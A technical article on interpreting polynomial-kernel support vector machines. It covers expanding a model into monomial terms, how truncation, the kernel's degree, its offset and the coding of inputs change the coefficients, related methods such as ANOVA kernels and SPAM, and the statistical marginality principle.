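There is no agreed value at which H counts as large. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes Friedman and Popescu's remedy of generating artificial datasets without interactions and calculating H for them. Calculating H on a random sample of the data saves time but makes the estimate less stable.

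Reading coefficients from the expansion avoids the sampling and the ratio, but it works only for models with a polynomial form, whereas H applies to any model. The expansion also doesn't supply a threshold. It gives the spurious 0.05 exactly, and a reader still has to check whether that coefficient would persist if the model were trained on a new sample.

### The breast cancer test and SHAP

The second example on the PyPI page uses the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements of each tumour. An SVM with a quadratic kernel, trained on standardised inputs, reached 97.3% accuracy. In the ranking, 29 of the 30 plain features came above the squares and products. The developers conclude that a linear model might be enough.

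That may be right, but the ranking is weak evidence for it, because the 465 squares and products can have a large total even if each one is small. If each contributed a tenth as much as a typical plain feature, and all had the same sign, they would outweigh the 30 plain features by 46.5 to 30. The totals by degree are a better guide, and the package can also plot them for single cases.

The kernel settings may also have favoured the plain features. In the five-input example, the offset was √2 and the scale was set by scikit-learn's "scale" option, which gives 1/30 for 30 standardised inputs. With those settings, κ would be about 42 times larger for a plain feature than for a product of two features, so the order of the list would partly reflect the kernel. Training a linear SVM on the same data and comparing its accuracy would be a more direct test.

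The developers also compare one prediction with its explanation by SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco write in *PolySHAP* that calculating these values exactly requires 2^d evaluations for d features, which is over a billion for 30 features. The widely used KernelSHAP instead approximates the values from a small number of random subsets of features.

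For a case from the negative class with a score of −1.44, the SHAP and ExplainPolySVM explanations were similar in sign and magnitude. This agreement is reassuring about the software but provides little evidence about interactions. In a linear model whose inputs average zero, a feature's usual Shapley value equals its term contribution, so a mostly linear model will give similar lists by both methods. The lists differ in length because SHAP has one entry per feature, which includes that feature's interactions, while ExplainPolySVM has one entry per term.

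A harder test would use a case like (2,1) in the running example, where x1·x2 contributes 12. SHAP has no separate entry for that term, so it splits the 12 between x1 and x2.

### Finding the largest weights without the full list

All these rankings assume that computing every coefficient is feasible. In *To feature space and back*, Brown, Tsamardinos and Hardin (2012) developed a search for the terms with the largest absolute feature-space weights that examines only a limited number of terms, p, set by the user. With m features, degree d and s support vectors, they report that the search requires computation proportional to dms + sdp. Computing every weight requires computation proportional to s·d·C(m+d, d), where C(m+d, d) is the number of monomials.

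With 10,000 features, degree 2 and 100 support vectors, there are about 50 million monomials, and the full list takes about 10 billion steps. A search limited to 10,000 terms takes about 4 million. (The publisher's abstract of the paper by Brown and colleagues has s² instead of s in the first part of the cost. The search would then take about 200 million steps, still a fiftieth of the full cost.)

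The method is a heuristic, so it can miss a large weight. Any search that skips terms runs this risk, because the weights of single features may not indicate the weight of their product. Suppose the positive class is (1,1) and (−1,−1), the negative class is (1,−1) and (−1,1), and all four points have equal weight in the dual form. The weights of x1, x2 and both squares are then zero, and the model contains only the x1·x2 term. A search that built products only from features with large individual weights would miss this term.

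Brown and colleagues tested their method on several simulated datasets with known true weights and report that it effectively identified the largest ones. On several real datasets with many features, they built new classifiers from the terms it returned. These performed about as well as models built with all the variables or with those that variable-selection methods chose.

Even a perfect search would find only the largest weights, which need not belong to the variables that matter most for prediction. *A Theoretical Characterization of Linear SVM-Based Feature Selection* proves that, with unlimited data, a linear SVM gives zero weight to irrelevant variables. It also gives examples where the SVM assigns zero weight to a variable needed for the best possible estimate, and non-zero weight to one that is superfluous given the others. A polynomial SVM is a linear SVM over monomials, so there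 is no reason to expect its weights to be a more reliable guide. The dissertation *Novel Methods for Variable Selection in Non-faithful Domains, Understanding Support Vector Machines* presents the same search for large weights but selects variables with a separate algorithm, which produced models with only two or three features on two real datasets.

### What a shortened list loses

Vinge and colleagues claim "full fidelity to the original model" for their expansion. This is true of the complete sum but not of a chart that shows only the top terms, and most charts of large models have to omit some terms.

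In the running example, x1 ranks last by every measure. Dropping it looks harmless, and both training points keep their class. But at (1,1) the full model gives

3 + 6 + 2 + 4 − 13.5 = 1.5

and without the 2 from x1 the score is −0.5. The least important term in the model decides the class of this input.

The error arises partly because the constant was fitted with x1 in the model. The dropped term contributed 3 on average at the training points, so one could add 3 to the constant, making it −10.5. This corrects the sign at (1,1), where the score becomes 2.5, but makes it wrong at (0,3), where the full model gives −1.5 and the shortened one now gives 1.5. A constant cannot fully replace the dropped term, because that term varies from point to point.

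The earlier PyPI page for ExplainPolySVM describes a test of shortening the list on the tube data. The 19 terms were removed one at a time, starting with the least important, and accuracy was measured on 100 test sets of 1,000 cases each. Median accuracy rose slightly as the small terms were removed, but fell to just above chance when the second most important term was removed. The model needs the squares of both the first two features to measure distance from the axis, because a single square measures distance in only one direction.

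The small rise in accuracy suggests that the minor terms were mostly fitting noise. It also proves that the shortened model is not faithful to the original, since accuracy can't change unless some predictions do. The classifiers that Brown and colleagues built from top-weighted terms perform well, which shows that those terms carry enough information to predict well. But these classifiers have new coefficients, so they don't describe the old ones either.

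ExplainPolySVM lets a user shorten the list by keeping a fixed number of terms, a fixed fraction of them, or enough of the top terms to reach a chosen share of the total importance, such as 99%. None of these rules by itself limits the error in a prediction, because a small coefficient can multiply a large monomial. If every input lies between −1 and 1, so does every monomial, and dropping terms changes the score by at most the sum of their absolute raw coefficients. Any case whose score is further from zero than that sum keeps its class. This guarantee can fail when inputs fall outside that range. For example, an input of 3 gives a cubic term with a coefficient of 0.1 a contribution of 2.7.

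A simple remedy for single predictions is to add up the omitted terms and show them as one entry. At (1,1), the chart would then show 6 from x1·x2, 4 from x2, 3 from x1², 2 from the omitted terms and −13.5 from the constant. The entries still add up to the score of 1.5, and a reader can see that the omitted terms sum to more than the score.

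## What the polynomial degree lets a reader see

The degree d is chosen before training and determines which terms the expansion can contain and how much of the model a reader can see in plots. A curve shows what one feature does, and a coloured surface shows what two features do together. No ordinary plot shows what three features do together, so the step from degree 2 to degree 3 matters most for a reader.

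### Counting the terms

At degree 1 the model is linear and has one weight per feature. With 30 features there are 30 weights to read.

Degree 2 adds 30 squares and 435 products of two features to the 30 linear terms, for a total of 495 terms besides the constant. The squares and products fit into the symmetric matrix that Vinge and McKelvey use, so a 30-by-30 heat map and a column of 30 plain weights show all 495. In the running example, 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5, the matrix is [3 3; 3 0] and the column is (2, 4).

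Interactions are also simple at degree 2. The only term containing both x1 and x2 is x1·x2, so one more unit of x2 changes the slope in x1 by the same amount everywhere (by 6 in the example). Degree 3 adds x1²·x2 and x1·x2², so the interaction can be strong in one region and reversed in another. It can then be described by a surface over x1 and x2, but not by a single coefficient.

A surface plotted over two features can't show a three-way interaction such as x1·x2·x3. With 30 features, a degree-3 polynomial has 5,455 terms besides the constant, and 4,060 of them are products of three different features. In *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines*, Blondel, Ishihata and colleagues (2016) treat the degree-3 weights as a tensor, here a cube of 27,000 numbers, compared with a square of 900 for the degree-2 weights.

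This table gives the counts for 30 features, leaving out the constant.

| Degree | Terms in one feature | Terms in two features | Terms in three or more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 435 | 0 | 495 |
| 3 | 90 | 1,305 | 4,060 | 5,455 |
| 4 | 120 | 2,610 | 43,645 | 46,375 |
| 5 | 150 | 4,350 | 320,131 | 324,631 |

With p features, there are C(p,s)·C(d,s) monomials that contain exactly s of them. There are C(p,s) ways to choose the features and C(d,s) ways to give each one a positive exponent without the total exceeding d.

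At degree 2 and above, 30 curves and 435 surfaces can show every term that involves one or two features. These plots omit no terms at degree 2, 74% of terms at degree 3 and almost 99% at degree 5.

The polynomial degree sets only an upper limit on interaction order. A degree-5 model of two inputs has 20 terms, and one surface plot shows their combined effect. Even in a degree-5 model with 30 inputs, the three-way terms may have little weight, so the shares by interaction order are worth computing.

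A low degree also restricts the shape of each feature's own effect. At degree 2 that effect is a parabola, so the effect of a dose, for example, can't be flat at low doses, rise in the middle and level off at high ones. Lowering the degree to 2 to remove three-way terms also rules out such shapes.

### How the offset weights each degree

The offset c influences how much of the allowed degree a model uses. Grouping the multiplied-out kernel by degree gives

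(c + γ x·z)^d = Σ C(d,k) · c^(d−k) · γ^k · (x·z)^k

where k runs from 0 to d. The number in front of (x·z)^k is the kernel's weight on degree k. For the cubic kernel with γ = 1, the weights are as follows.

| Offset c | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 300 | 30 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Giving a degree a larger weight increases κ for every term of that degree, so training penalizes those terms less. The fit relies more on plain features when c = 10 and more on cubic terms when c = 0.1.

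The running example shows how strong this effect can be. Keep the two training points and their signed weights of +1 and −1, but leave c open:

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + c·(2x1 + 4x2) + constant

The scores of the two points differ by 27 + 10c. The plain features contribute 10c of that, which is 4% at c = 0.1, 27% at c = 1 and 79% at c = 10. After rescaling, all three models give the training points scores of exactly +1 and −1. Two analysts using the same data and degree could therefore disagree about whether their models are mostly interaction or mostly linear, and they could not tell from the training data which model is better.

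Setting c = 0 removes every term of degree below d and gives what Blondel and colleagues call the homogeneous polynomial kernel. At degree 2 this kernel has no linear terms, so the example becomes 3x1² + 6x1·x2 − 10.5, where −10.5 is the SVM's separate constant b. Reversing the sign of every input leaves squares and products unchanged, so (2,1) and (−2,−1) always get the same score. If the inputs are standardised, a patient far above average on every measurement gets the same prediction as one equally far below.

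In a degree-3 polynomial kernel with 30 features, setting the constant c to 0 removes all 495 terms of degrees 1 and 2, including every product of two features. Such a model lacks x1·x2 because of the kernel, so the missing term is not evidence about the data.

### The nomogram study

Van Belle and colleagues tested how much of an SVM one can explain with plots of one or two features. They group the terms of the expansion like this:

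f(x) = constant + Σ fp(xp) + Σ fpq(xp, xq) + remainder

Here fp is the sum of the terms that contain only feature p, fpq is the sum of the terms that contain exactly p and q, and the remainder holds the terms with three or more features. In the running example, f1 is 3x1² + 2x1, f2 is 4x2 and f12 is 6x1·x2. The plots show each fp as a colour bar and each fpq as a coloured square. The colour bars follow a design that *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models* (Van Belle and Van Calster, 2015) applied to risks such as stroke.

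A term with three distinct features requires at least three inputs and a degree of at least 3, so the remainder is exactly zero when either number is 2 or less.

A reader can compute this split for a single case without listing any terms. Setting an input to zero removes every term that contains it, so a few extra predictions are enough. In the running example, the score is −13.5 at (0,0), 2.5 at (2,0), −9.5 at (0,1) and 18.5 at (2,1). The part for x1 alone is 2.5 + 13.5 = 16, the part for x2 alone is −9.5 + 13.5 = 4, and the pair part is 18.5 + 13.5 − 16 − 4 = 12. For 30 inputs, 467 predictions give every one-feature and two-feature part at any degree, and the rest of the score is the remainder.

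Van Belle and colleagues fixed both the scale and the offset at 1 and chose the degree, from 1 to 4, by cross-validation. Their simulated datasets had 1,000 cases, half of them for training, and three inputs, only two of which mattered.

In one simulation, the two classes lay on concentric circles. Cross-validation chose degree 2, so the plots were exact. The SVM classified every case correctly using only the separate effects of the two relevant inputs, as it should, since the squared distance from the centre is x1² + x2². (With a Gaussian kernel, the first model they tried had such a large remainder that the plots gave the model's own class for only 41% of training cases.)

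The other simulation was a checkerboard of nine blocks, for which cross-validation chose degree 4. The SVM classified 99% of training cases and 96% of test cases correctly. Four of its 34 possible terms contain all three inputs, but their combined contribution was negligible. Without them, the model assigned the same class in 99% of training cases, and the plots correctly showed that the third input was unnecessary.

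The real data for the polynomial kernel came from a German bank. An SVM of degree 2 used six inputs to predict whether an applicant was creditworthy, with a test accuracy of 76%. Most interactions were close to zero, and the strongest effects came from account balance, loan duration, loan amount and their interactions.

Van Belle and colleagues then trained a new SVM on those three inputs alone. They selected degree 3 by cross-validation, which leaves only one term, balance × duration × amount, in the remainder. Dropping it changed the predicted class in about 1% of cases. Test accuracy was again 76%. A logistic regression on the same three inputs and their pairwise products reached 77%, so the extra flexibility of degree 3 seems to have helped little.

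A reader can't interpret the credit model's plots one at a time. The bar for loan duration shows that longer loans by themselves lower an applicant's score, but interactions can reverse that effect. Van Belle and colleagues lengthened the loan from 35 to 50 months for an applicant in the top balance category who wanted to borrow 10,000. The contribution from duration fell by 0.84, but its interaction with balance rose by 0.73 and its interaction with amount rose by 0.89, so the score improved by 0.78 overall.

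The study warns that a component's size does not always reflect its importance, because a feature's own effect and its interactions can cancel. Its clinical example, on diabetes, used a Gaussian kernel, so the study has no clinical result for polynomial kernels.

They advise preferring a lower degree when several settings do equally well in cross-validation, because the resulting model is more likely to be explainable. For polynomial kernels, this follows from the algebra, at least when choosing between degree 2 and a higher degree. But the experiments that retuned a model to make it readable all used the Gaussian kernel.

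When the degree is 3 or more, a reader needs to check the size of the remainder, but even a large remainder may not reflect a real three-way effect. Suppose the running example used the kernel (1 + x·z)³ and had a third input, x3, that equals 1 at both training points and so does nothing to separate the classes. The terms x1·x2 and x1·x2·x3 would both have κ = 6 and change by 3 between the points, so each would get a coefficient of 18. Wherever x3 is 1, the two terms are equal, so a plot that omits the remainder shows only half of their joint effect.

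### ANOVA kernels

An ANOVA kernel limits the interaction order directly, instead of lowering the degree, by leaving out monomials that contain too many features. In the basic version that Blondel and colleagues describe, the kernel of order m uses only products of m distinct features. For two features and m = 2, the kernel is x1z1·x2z2.

The kernel takes little computation. At order 2, it equals half the difference between (x·z)² and the sum of the squares (xj·zj)². For the points (2,1) and (1,−1), the feature-by-feature products are 2 and −1, so the formula gives (1 − 5)/2 = −2, the same as multiplying 2 by −1.

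The basic kernel has no plain features, so *Higher-Order Factorization Machines* (2016) adds up the kernels of orders 1 to m and lets each order have its own weight. With 30 features and m = 2, the model has 465 terms, all of them plain features or products of two. Fitted to the two training points with equal weights, it is proportional to

x1 + 2x2 + 3x1·x2 − 3

This gives scores of 7 and −7, so it separates the points as well as the polynomial kernel did. But it has no squared terms, so the score changes linearly with each feature when the other inputs are held fixed. The model therefore cannot represent a risk that is higher for the young and the old than for people in between.

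More general ANOVA kernels remove this restriction. *Gaussian Quadrature for Kernel Features* (2017) defines them as a sum over chosen sets of features, where each set contributes a product of one-dimensional kernels, one per feature. The size of the largest set limits the interaction order, and the one-dimensional kernel controls the shape of the curves.

Suppose the one-dimensional kernel is xz + (xz)² + (xz)³ and the feature sets are all single features and all pairs. Each feature can then have a power of up to 3, and terms such as x1³·x2³ reach degree 6. With 30 features, there are 90 terms in one feature and 3,915 in two, and the 30 curves and 435 surfaces show all of them. An ordinary polynomial kernel of degree 6 would have about 1.9 million terms.

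A model limited to pairwise terms can't represent a three-way effect, even if the data contain one. It will approximate the effect with pairs where it can, and a reader can't tell from the surfaces that this has happened. An ANOVA kernel also requires training a new model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing SVM.

The choice of sets can be even more restrictive. To make computation fast, *Learning in High-Dimensional Feature Spaces Using ANOVA-Based Fast Matrix-Vector Multiplication* (2021) divides the features into non-overlapping groups of three, so features in different groups can't interact. Van Belle and colleagues suggest choosing the sets from evidence by plotting an ordinary SVM, picking out the parts that matter, and training an ANOVA kernel that contains only those.

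Flexible curves also make interactions hard to fit directly, because they require many coefficients. Rügamer (2024), in *Scalable Higher-Order Tensor Product Spline Models*, considers models that build each curve from simple pieces, typically 10 to 20 per feature. With 10 pieces per feature and 30 features, all the pairs together need 43,500 coefficients and all the triples need about 4 million. To avoid fitting this many, he replaces the separate coefficients with products of a few learned factors.

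### Low-rank polynomials and SPAM

The same kind of factoring works for ordinary polynomials. Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, call their version SPAM, for Scalable Polynomial Additive Models. It has the form

P(x) = b + u·x + Σ λi (vi·x)² + Σ μi (wi·x)³ + …

where training learns the vectors u, vi and wi and the numbers λi and μi. The number of terms in each sum is its rank. A full cubic part for 30 features has 4,960 separate coefficients, but at rank 10 it takes only 310 numbers to store.

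Each (vi·x)² is a polynomial kernel with c = 0 that compares x with vi. Blondel and colleagues had already shown that models of this kind are kernel models that learn their comparison points instead of taking them from the data. The expansion therefore works as before, and the coefficient of x1·x2 is 2·Σ λi·vi1·vi2.

A low rank ties the coefficients to one another. At rank 1, the degree-2 part is λ(v1x1 + v2x2)², so x1 and x2 can interact only if both squares are present too. The closest rank-1 matrix to the example's [3 3; 3 0] gives

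3.51x1² + 4.34x1·x2 + 1.34x2²

The interaction coefficient has shrunk from 6 to 4.34, and there is now an x2² term that the original model did not have. A rank-2 model would reproduce the original exactly. With many features, a reader can't easily tell which coefficients the data support and which result from the low rank.

In SPAM, Dubey and colleagues also take roots of the inputs before multiplying them, because products of numbers between 0 and 1 get smaller as the degree rises. For positive inputs, the pair term is √(x1·x2) instead of x1·x2, so inputs of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.55 instead of 0.3. This turns x1² into x1 as well, so the basic pairwise model has no curved single-feature terms. A "neural" version restores them by passing each feature through a small neural network.

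Low rank saves storage and computation, but it doesn't shorten the list of interactions. To shorten it, Dubey and colleagues added a penalty that pushes entries of the vectors to zero. On a task with 200 bird species and 278 attributes, such as beak shape, the model reached competitive accuracy with 6% of the possible interactions, which is still about 2,300 pairs.

Dubey and colleagues also tested whether people can use explanations that contain pairs. Participants saw the seven largest contributions to a prediction and had to guess which of two bird species the model had chosen. They were right 71% of the time with SPAM, 67% with a linear model and 65% with LIME, which fits a simple approximation around one prediction of a neural network. On average, 3.1 of SPAM's seven terms were pairs. Longer explanations lowered accuracy. Dubey and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are the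 "sweet spot" between accuracy and readability. However, the explanations contained no three-way terms, so the study didn't test how much harder those would be to use.

### Are pairs enough?

Dubey and colleagues found that pairwise SPAM models matched or beat a deep neural network on six of seven datasets. Some of these results depended on the flexible curves of the neural version. On California house prices, the basic pairwise model had an error of 0.647, compared with 0.491 for the neural version and 0.501 for the deep network. These results are evidence about interaction order 2, but a polynomial kernel of degree 2 may well do worse because it has the same limit on interactions and much stiffer curves.

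The exception was a forest cover dataset. The neural version reached 77.7% accuracy with pairwise interactions and 88.6% with three-way interactions, while the deep network reached 96.9%. Enlarging the small networks raised the three-way model's accuracy to 94.1%, so part of the gap came from limits on the curves those networks could fit, not from missing interactions.

On tabular data, XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted decision trees, can be harder to match than a neural network. Its error on the house prices (0.443) was lower than that of either version of SPAM. In another comparison on nine datasets, it beat both pairwise versions on six, although several of the margins were small.

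Other researchers have limited the interaction order in different kinds of additive model. In *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, Enouen and Liu (2022) trained networks with maximum orders of 1, 2, 3 and 5 on hospital records with 30 features. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these networks scored 0.848, 0.855, 0.856 and 0.856, and an unrestricted network scored 0.844. Adding pairs produced almost all of the small gain over order 1, but Enouen and Liu stress that the best order differs between datasets.

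In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) added just four interactions to a tree-based additive model, working with small datasets of fewer than 2,000 cases and 10 features. Across a collection of regression tasks, the model's average rank was 2.26, better than XGBoost's 3.30 but behind the 1.63 of TabPFN, a large pretrained network. A few well-chosen interactions can evidently make an additive model competitive. Some of the four could involve three features, so this isn't a test of pairs alone.

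Models limited to pairs of features do worst when the true relationship multiplies several quantities. In *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024) generated noise-free data from physics formulas and measured how much of the variation each model explained. For the distance between two points in a plane, single-feature curves explained 23%, adding pairs raised this to 97%, and XGBoost reached 99%. For the power radiated by an accelerating charge, which multiplies and divides powers of four variables, the model with pairs explained 84% and XGBoost 99%. Someone who expects such a formula has good reason to try a higher degree.

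Kacprzyk and van der Schaar add that shared features make pairs harder to read than their number alone would. Understanding one feature may require looking at the surfaces of many pairs at once, as it did on a small scale in the loan example.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) measures how interactions affect explainability by counting how many features one must know to guarantee a prediction. In additive neural networks, adding all pairwise interactions improved accuracy on three of four datasets and left it unchanged on the fourth, but it made these sets of features larger on all four. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.4% while the average set grew from 3.7 features to 6.6. A sparse model with only some of the pairs reached 68.0% accuracy with an average of 2.6 features.

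## How the origin, scale and coding of inputs change the coefficients

The degree of a kernel limits which terms an expansion can contain, but the coefficients of those terms also depend on how the inputs are recorded. Temperature can be measured from the freezing point of water or from absolute zero, and a yes-or-no answer can be coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1. Expressing an already fitted model in a different coding can change its coefficients. Changing the coding before training can also change the model itself.

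### Moving the origin

The running example is

f(x) = 3x1² + 6x1·x2 + 2x1 + 4x2 − 13.5

Suppose someone measures x1 from 1 instead of 0, so that the new input is u = x1 − 1. Substituting u + 1 for x1 and multiplying out gives

f = 3u² + 6u·x2 + 8u + 10x2 − 8.5

Every prediction is the same as before. At (2,1), where u = 1, the terms contribute 3, 6, 8 and 10, which add up to 18.5 with the constant. In the original coding, the contributions at that input were 12, 12, 4 and 4. The x2 term was tied for the smallest contribution and is now the largest.

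Measuring x1 from −2/3 instead gives

f = 3u² + 6u·x2 − 2u − 13.5

Now x2 has no term of its own, and the linear coefficient of x1 has changed sign. A reader might conclude from this list that x2 matters only in combination with x1, but would see a clear separate effect of x2 in the first list.

Both lists are right, because a linear coefficient is the slope of the function at the origin. The slope of f in x2 is 4 + 6x1, which is 4 at x1 = 0, 10 at x1 = 1 and zero at x1 = −2/3. So the 4 in the original list is the effect of x2 when x1 = 0, a value no patient would have if x1 were blood pressure.

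Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, give an example with a single square, (x1 − 0.5)². The linear coefficient of x1 is −1, 0 or 1 when x1 is measured from 0, 0.5 or 1. They conclude that a non-zero linear coefficient is not a proper test of whether an input matters in a quadratic model. Their own test counts an input as important if its linear coefficient, or any degree-2 coefficient that involves it, is non-zero. This gives the same answer from every origin. (Their printed formula for the new linear coefficient counts the squared term once instead of twice. In the running example it would give u a coefficient of 5 instead of 8.)

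### Which coefficients survive a shift

Moving the origin of each input xj by aj replaces xj with uj + aj, so a monomial of degree n becomes a product of n factors. Expanding this product gives the same monomial in the new variables, with its old coefficient, plus other terms that each contain at least one constant aj and so have lower degree. Each monomial can therefore contribute only to the coefficients of lower-degree monomials when the origin shifts, and the coefficients of the highest-degree terms do not change.

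Martini, Rosales and colleagues (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, prove this for polynomials of any degree and add that a feature keeps its linear coefficient if it appears in no other monomial. More generally, a coefficient stays the same under every shift exactly when no other term in the model is a multiple of its monomial.

Moving the origin therefore doesn't change the interaction coefficients at degree 2, and the 6 on x1·x2 appears in all three versions above. At degree 3, it can change them. If a cubic model contains x1²·x2 but no x1·x2, substituting u = x1 − 1 turns x1²·x2 into u²·x2 + 2u·x2 + x2, which includes a pairwise product with a coefficient of 2.

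The origin also affects which terms appear safe to leave off a chart. With the origin at −2/3, the x2 term is zero, so leaving it out does not change the score. In the original coding, leaving out 4x2 changes the score at (2,1) by 4.

### Changing units and combining inputs

Changing the units causes fewer problems. If the recorded values of x1 double, each monomial's coefficient is halved once for every power of x1 in the monomial. The coefficients of x1², x1·x2, x1 and x2 go from 3, 6, 2 and 4 to 0.75, 3, 1 and 4, so x2 now has the largest coefficient. But every coefficient keeps its sign, and every term's contribution stays the same, because the monomial's value grows by the same factor as its coefficient shrinks.

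The coding of a yes-or-no input combines a shift with a change of scale. Suppose x1 is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The coefficient of x2 is then 4, which is the slope in the "no" group. If the labels are swapped it is 10, the slope in the "yes" group, and the interaction coefficient becomes −6. With −1 for "no" and 1 for "yes", the coefficient of x2 is 7, halfway between the two groups, and the interaction coefficient is 3. (One-hot coding, which gives each category its own column, has the further problem that the coefficients are no longer unique.)

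Even the highest-degree coefficients can change when a new input mixes two old ones. Suppose a dataset records the total s = x1 + x2 in place of x1, as a blood test might report total cholesterol and one of its components. The running example becomes

f = 3s² − 3x2² + 2s + 2x2 − 13.5

The interaction term has disappeared, and a squared term in x2 has appeared. Whether this function contains an interaction depends on which two quantities we use as inputs.

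### Refitting on recoded inputs

So far the fitted function has stayed the same. But analysts usually recode their data before training, and training a polynomial kernel model on shifted inputs gives a different function.

The kernel value of two points depends on where the origin is. For the training points (2,1) and (1,−1) it was 4. With u = x1 − 1, the points become (1,1) and (0,−1). Their inner product is −1, so the kernel (1 + x·z)² gives 0. The SVM for these points is 2/13 times

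u² + 2u·x2 + 2u + 4x2 − 2.5

This function differs from the original written in the new coordinates. Multiplying it by 3 gives the same degree-2 terms, but the linear coefficients are then 6 and 12 instead of 8 and 10.

The table below shows the SVM for the same two points under several codings. Every row is converted back to the original x1 and x2 so that the models can be compared.

| Inputs used in training | x1² | x1·x2 | x1 | x2 | Constant | Score at (0,2) |
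|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.73 | −0.30 |
| x1 measured from 1 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.54 | 0.08 |
| x1 measured from −10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −0.97 | 0.19 |
| x1 values doubled | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −1.24 | −1.17 |
| Both inputs centred | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.00 |
| Both inputs standardised | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 |

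All six models give the training points scores of exactly +1 and −1, but they disagree about the class of (0,2), and two have no interaction. Centring, which subtracts each input's mean, makes each of the two training points the negative of the other. Every square and product then has the same value at both points, so these terms cancel and only the linear terms can separate the points. With more than two training points, the cancellation would rarely be complete.

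The third row shows a problem that can arise with inputs such as calendar years, whose values lie far from zero. In the coding used for training, where u = x1 + 10, that model is proportional to 23u² + 46u·x2 + 2u + 4x2 plus a constant. The model is nearly linear between the training values of the inputs, even though its degree-2 terms have 99% of the squared feature-space weight, which would suggest strong curvature and interaction. Its slope in x1 varies by about 30% there, compared with a factor of ten for the SVM trained on the inputs as recorded. The degree-2 terms can produce a nearly linear model because u² is almost a straight line for u between 11 and 12.

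The penalty causes these differences. A shift moves part of each high-degree term into lower-degree terms, which are also penalised, so the solution with the smallest penalty in one coding does not have the smallest penalty in another. Doubling x1 lowers the penalty on terms in x1, because smaller weights then produce the same effect.

Multiplying all the inputs by the same number s has the same effect as multiplying γ by s². The manual page *dots function*, from the R package kernlab, describes the kernel's scale parameter as a way to normalise the data without modifying them. But a single γ can't correct for differences in units between inputs.

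### The marginality principle

Statisticians encountered the problem of the origin in ordinary regression, which uses no kernel or penalty. Griepentrog (1982), in *Linear Transformations of Polynomial Regression Models*, observes that textbooks disagreed about how to test lower-order coefficients. One probable reason is that recoding the inputs can change the t ratio of such a coefficient, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error.

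The usual response is the marginality principle, under which a model with a higher-order term should also include the lower-order terms it is built from. Nelder (1977), in *A Reformulation of Linear Models*, stated it for experiments with categorical factors and called models with an interaction but no main effects "of no practical interest".

Hao and Zhang quote his later argument for polynomials. A model with x1² but no x1 must have its turning point exactly at the origin, which is possible but very unlikely. A model with x1·x2 but neither x1 nor x2 must have a saddle point there. The running example has a saddle point at (−2/3, 1/3). Measuring x1 and x2 from that point removes both linear terms, but nobody would choose that origin without already knowing where the saddle point is.

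A polynomial model that obeys the principle is called well formulated, a term that Hao and Zhang trace to Peixoto in 1990. If such a model includes a monomial, it also includes every smaller monomial that divides it. Shifting the origin turns each monomial into a weighted sum of itself and these smaller monomials, so the shifted polynomial contains no new monomials, and least squares gives the same predictions from every origin.

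Martini and colleagues use five individuals and two genetic markers to show that omitting a marker's own term can make the interaction coefficient depend on the coding. They fitted a model by least squares with the product of the markers but without the second marker's own term. The interaction coefficient was −0.01 in the original coding and −1.16 after centring. When they included the second marker's term, the coefficient was −1.14 in both codings.

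In *Functional marginality and response-surface fitting* (2000), Nelder re-analysed two datasets for which selection procedures had picked polynomials that were not well formed. Adding the missing terms improved the fit and made it independent of how the inputs were coded. The better fit alone is weak evidence for including them, since adding terms never worsens a least-squares fit to the same data.

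An origin far from the data can also mislead a program that selects terms. Turlach, in *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al*, tested a method that adds terms to a model one at a time. According to Hao and Zhang, his data followed the formula

(x1 − 0.5)² + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + noise

with ten inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method always chose the six products of x2, x3, x4 and x5 first, although none of them is in the formula.

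The likely cause is that a product of two positive inputs tends to rise with their sum. Without the noise and the x1 term, the output has a correlation of 0.65 with x2·x3 and 0.5 with x2 alone. Centring the inputs before multiplying them reduces the product's correlation with the output to zero. To fix the problem, Turlach modified the method so that it respects marginality.

A polynomial kernel with a positive offset c includes every monomial up to its degree, so it is well formulated. Setting c = 0 removes the lower-degree terms, and the kernel is then no longer well formulated. A shortened list of terms that keeps x1·x2 but drops x2 is not well formulated either.

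Vining, Montgomery and colleagues (2005) dispute this rule in *The Hierarchy Principle in Designed Industrial Experiments*. They argue that models from such experiments are empirical approximations, so an arbitrary rule about their terms can lead to choosing a worse model. They think a model that breaks the rule may predict appreciably better and be no harder to interpret.

The distinction between lower-order and higher-order terms itself depends on the coding. *The marginality principle revisited* (Morris, van Smeden and Pham, 2023) describes an example that Dennis Lindley put to Nelder in 1977. Two factors each have levels 0 and 1, and the yield is 3 or 5 depending on the first factor alone. If we replace the first factor with one that records whether the original two differ, the yield has an interaction between the new factor and the second, but no main effects. Nelder replied that such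 recodings are well defined mathematically but may make no practical sense.

Morris and colleagues agree with Lindley. Heart rate seems to be the derived quantity because it is the number of beats divided by time, but someone who records the rate and the time would calculate the number of beats as their product, and would have to call that the interaction. They conclude that the principle helps in some cases but can't be applied without considering the context. However, they defend always including a constant, because without one a model's conclusions would depend on whether temperature was in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

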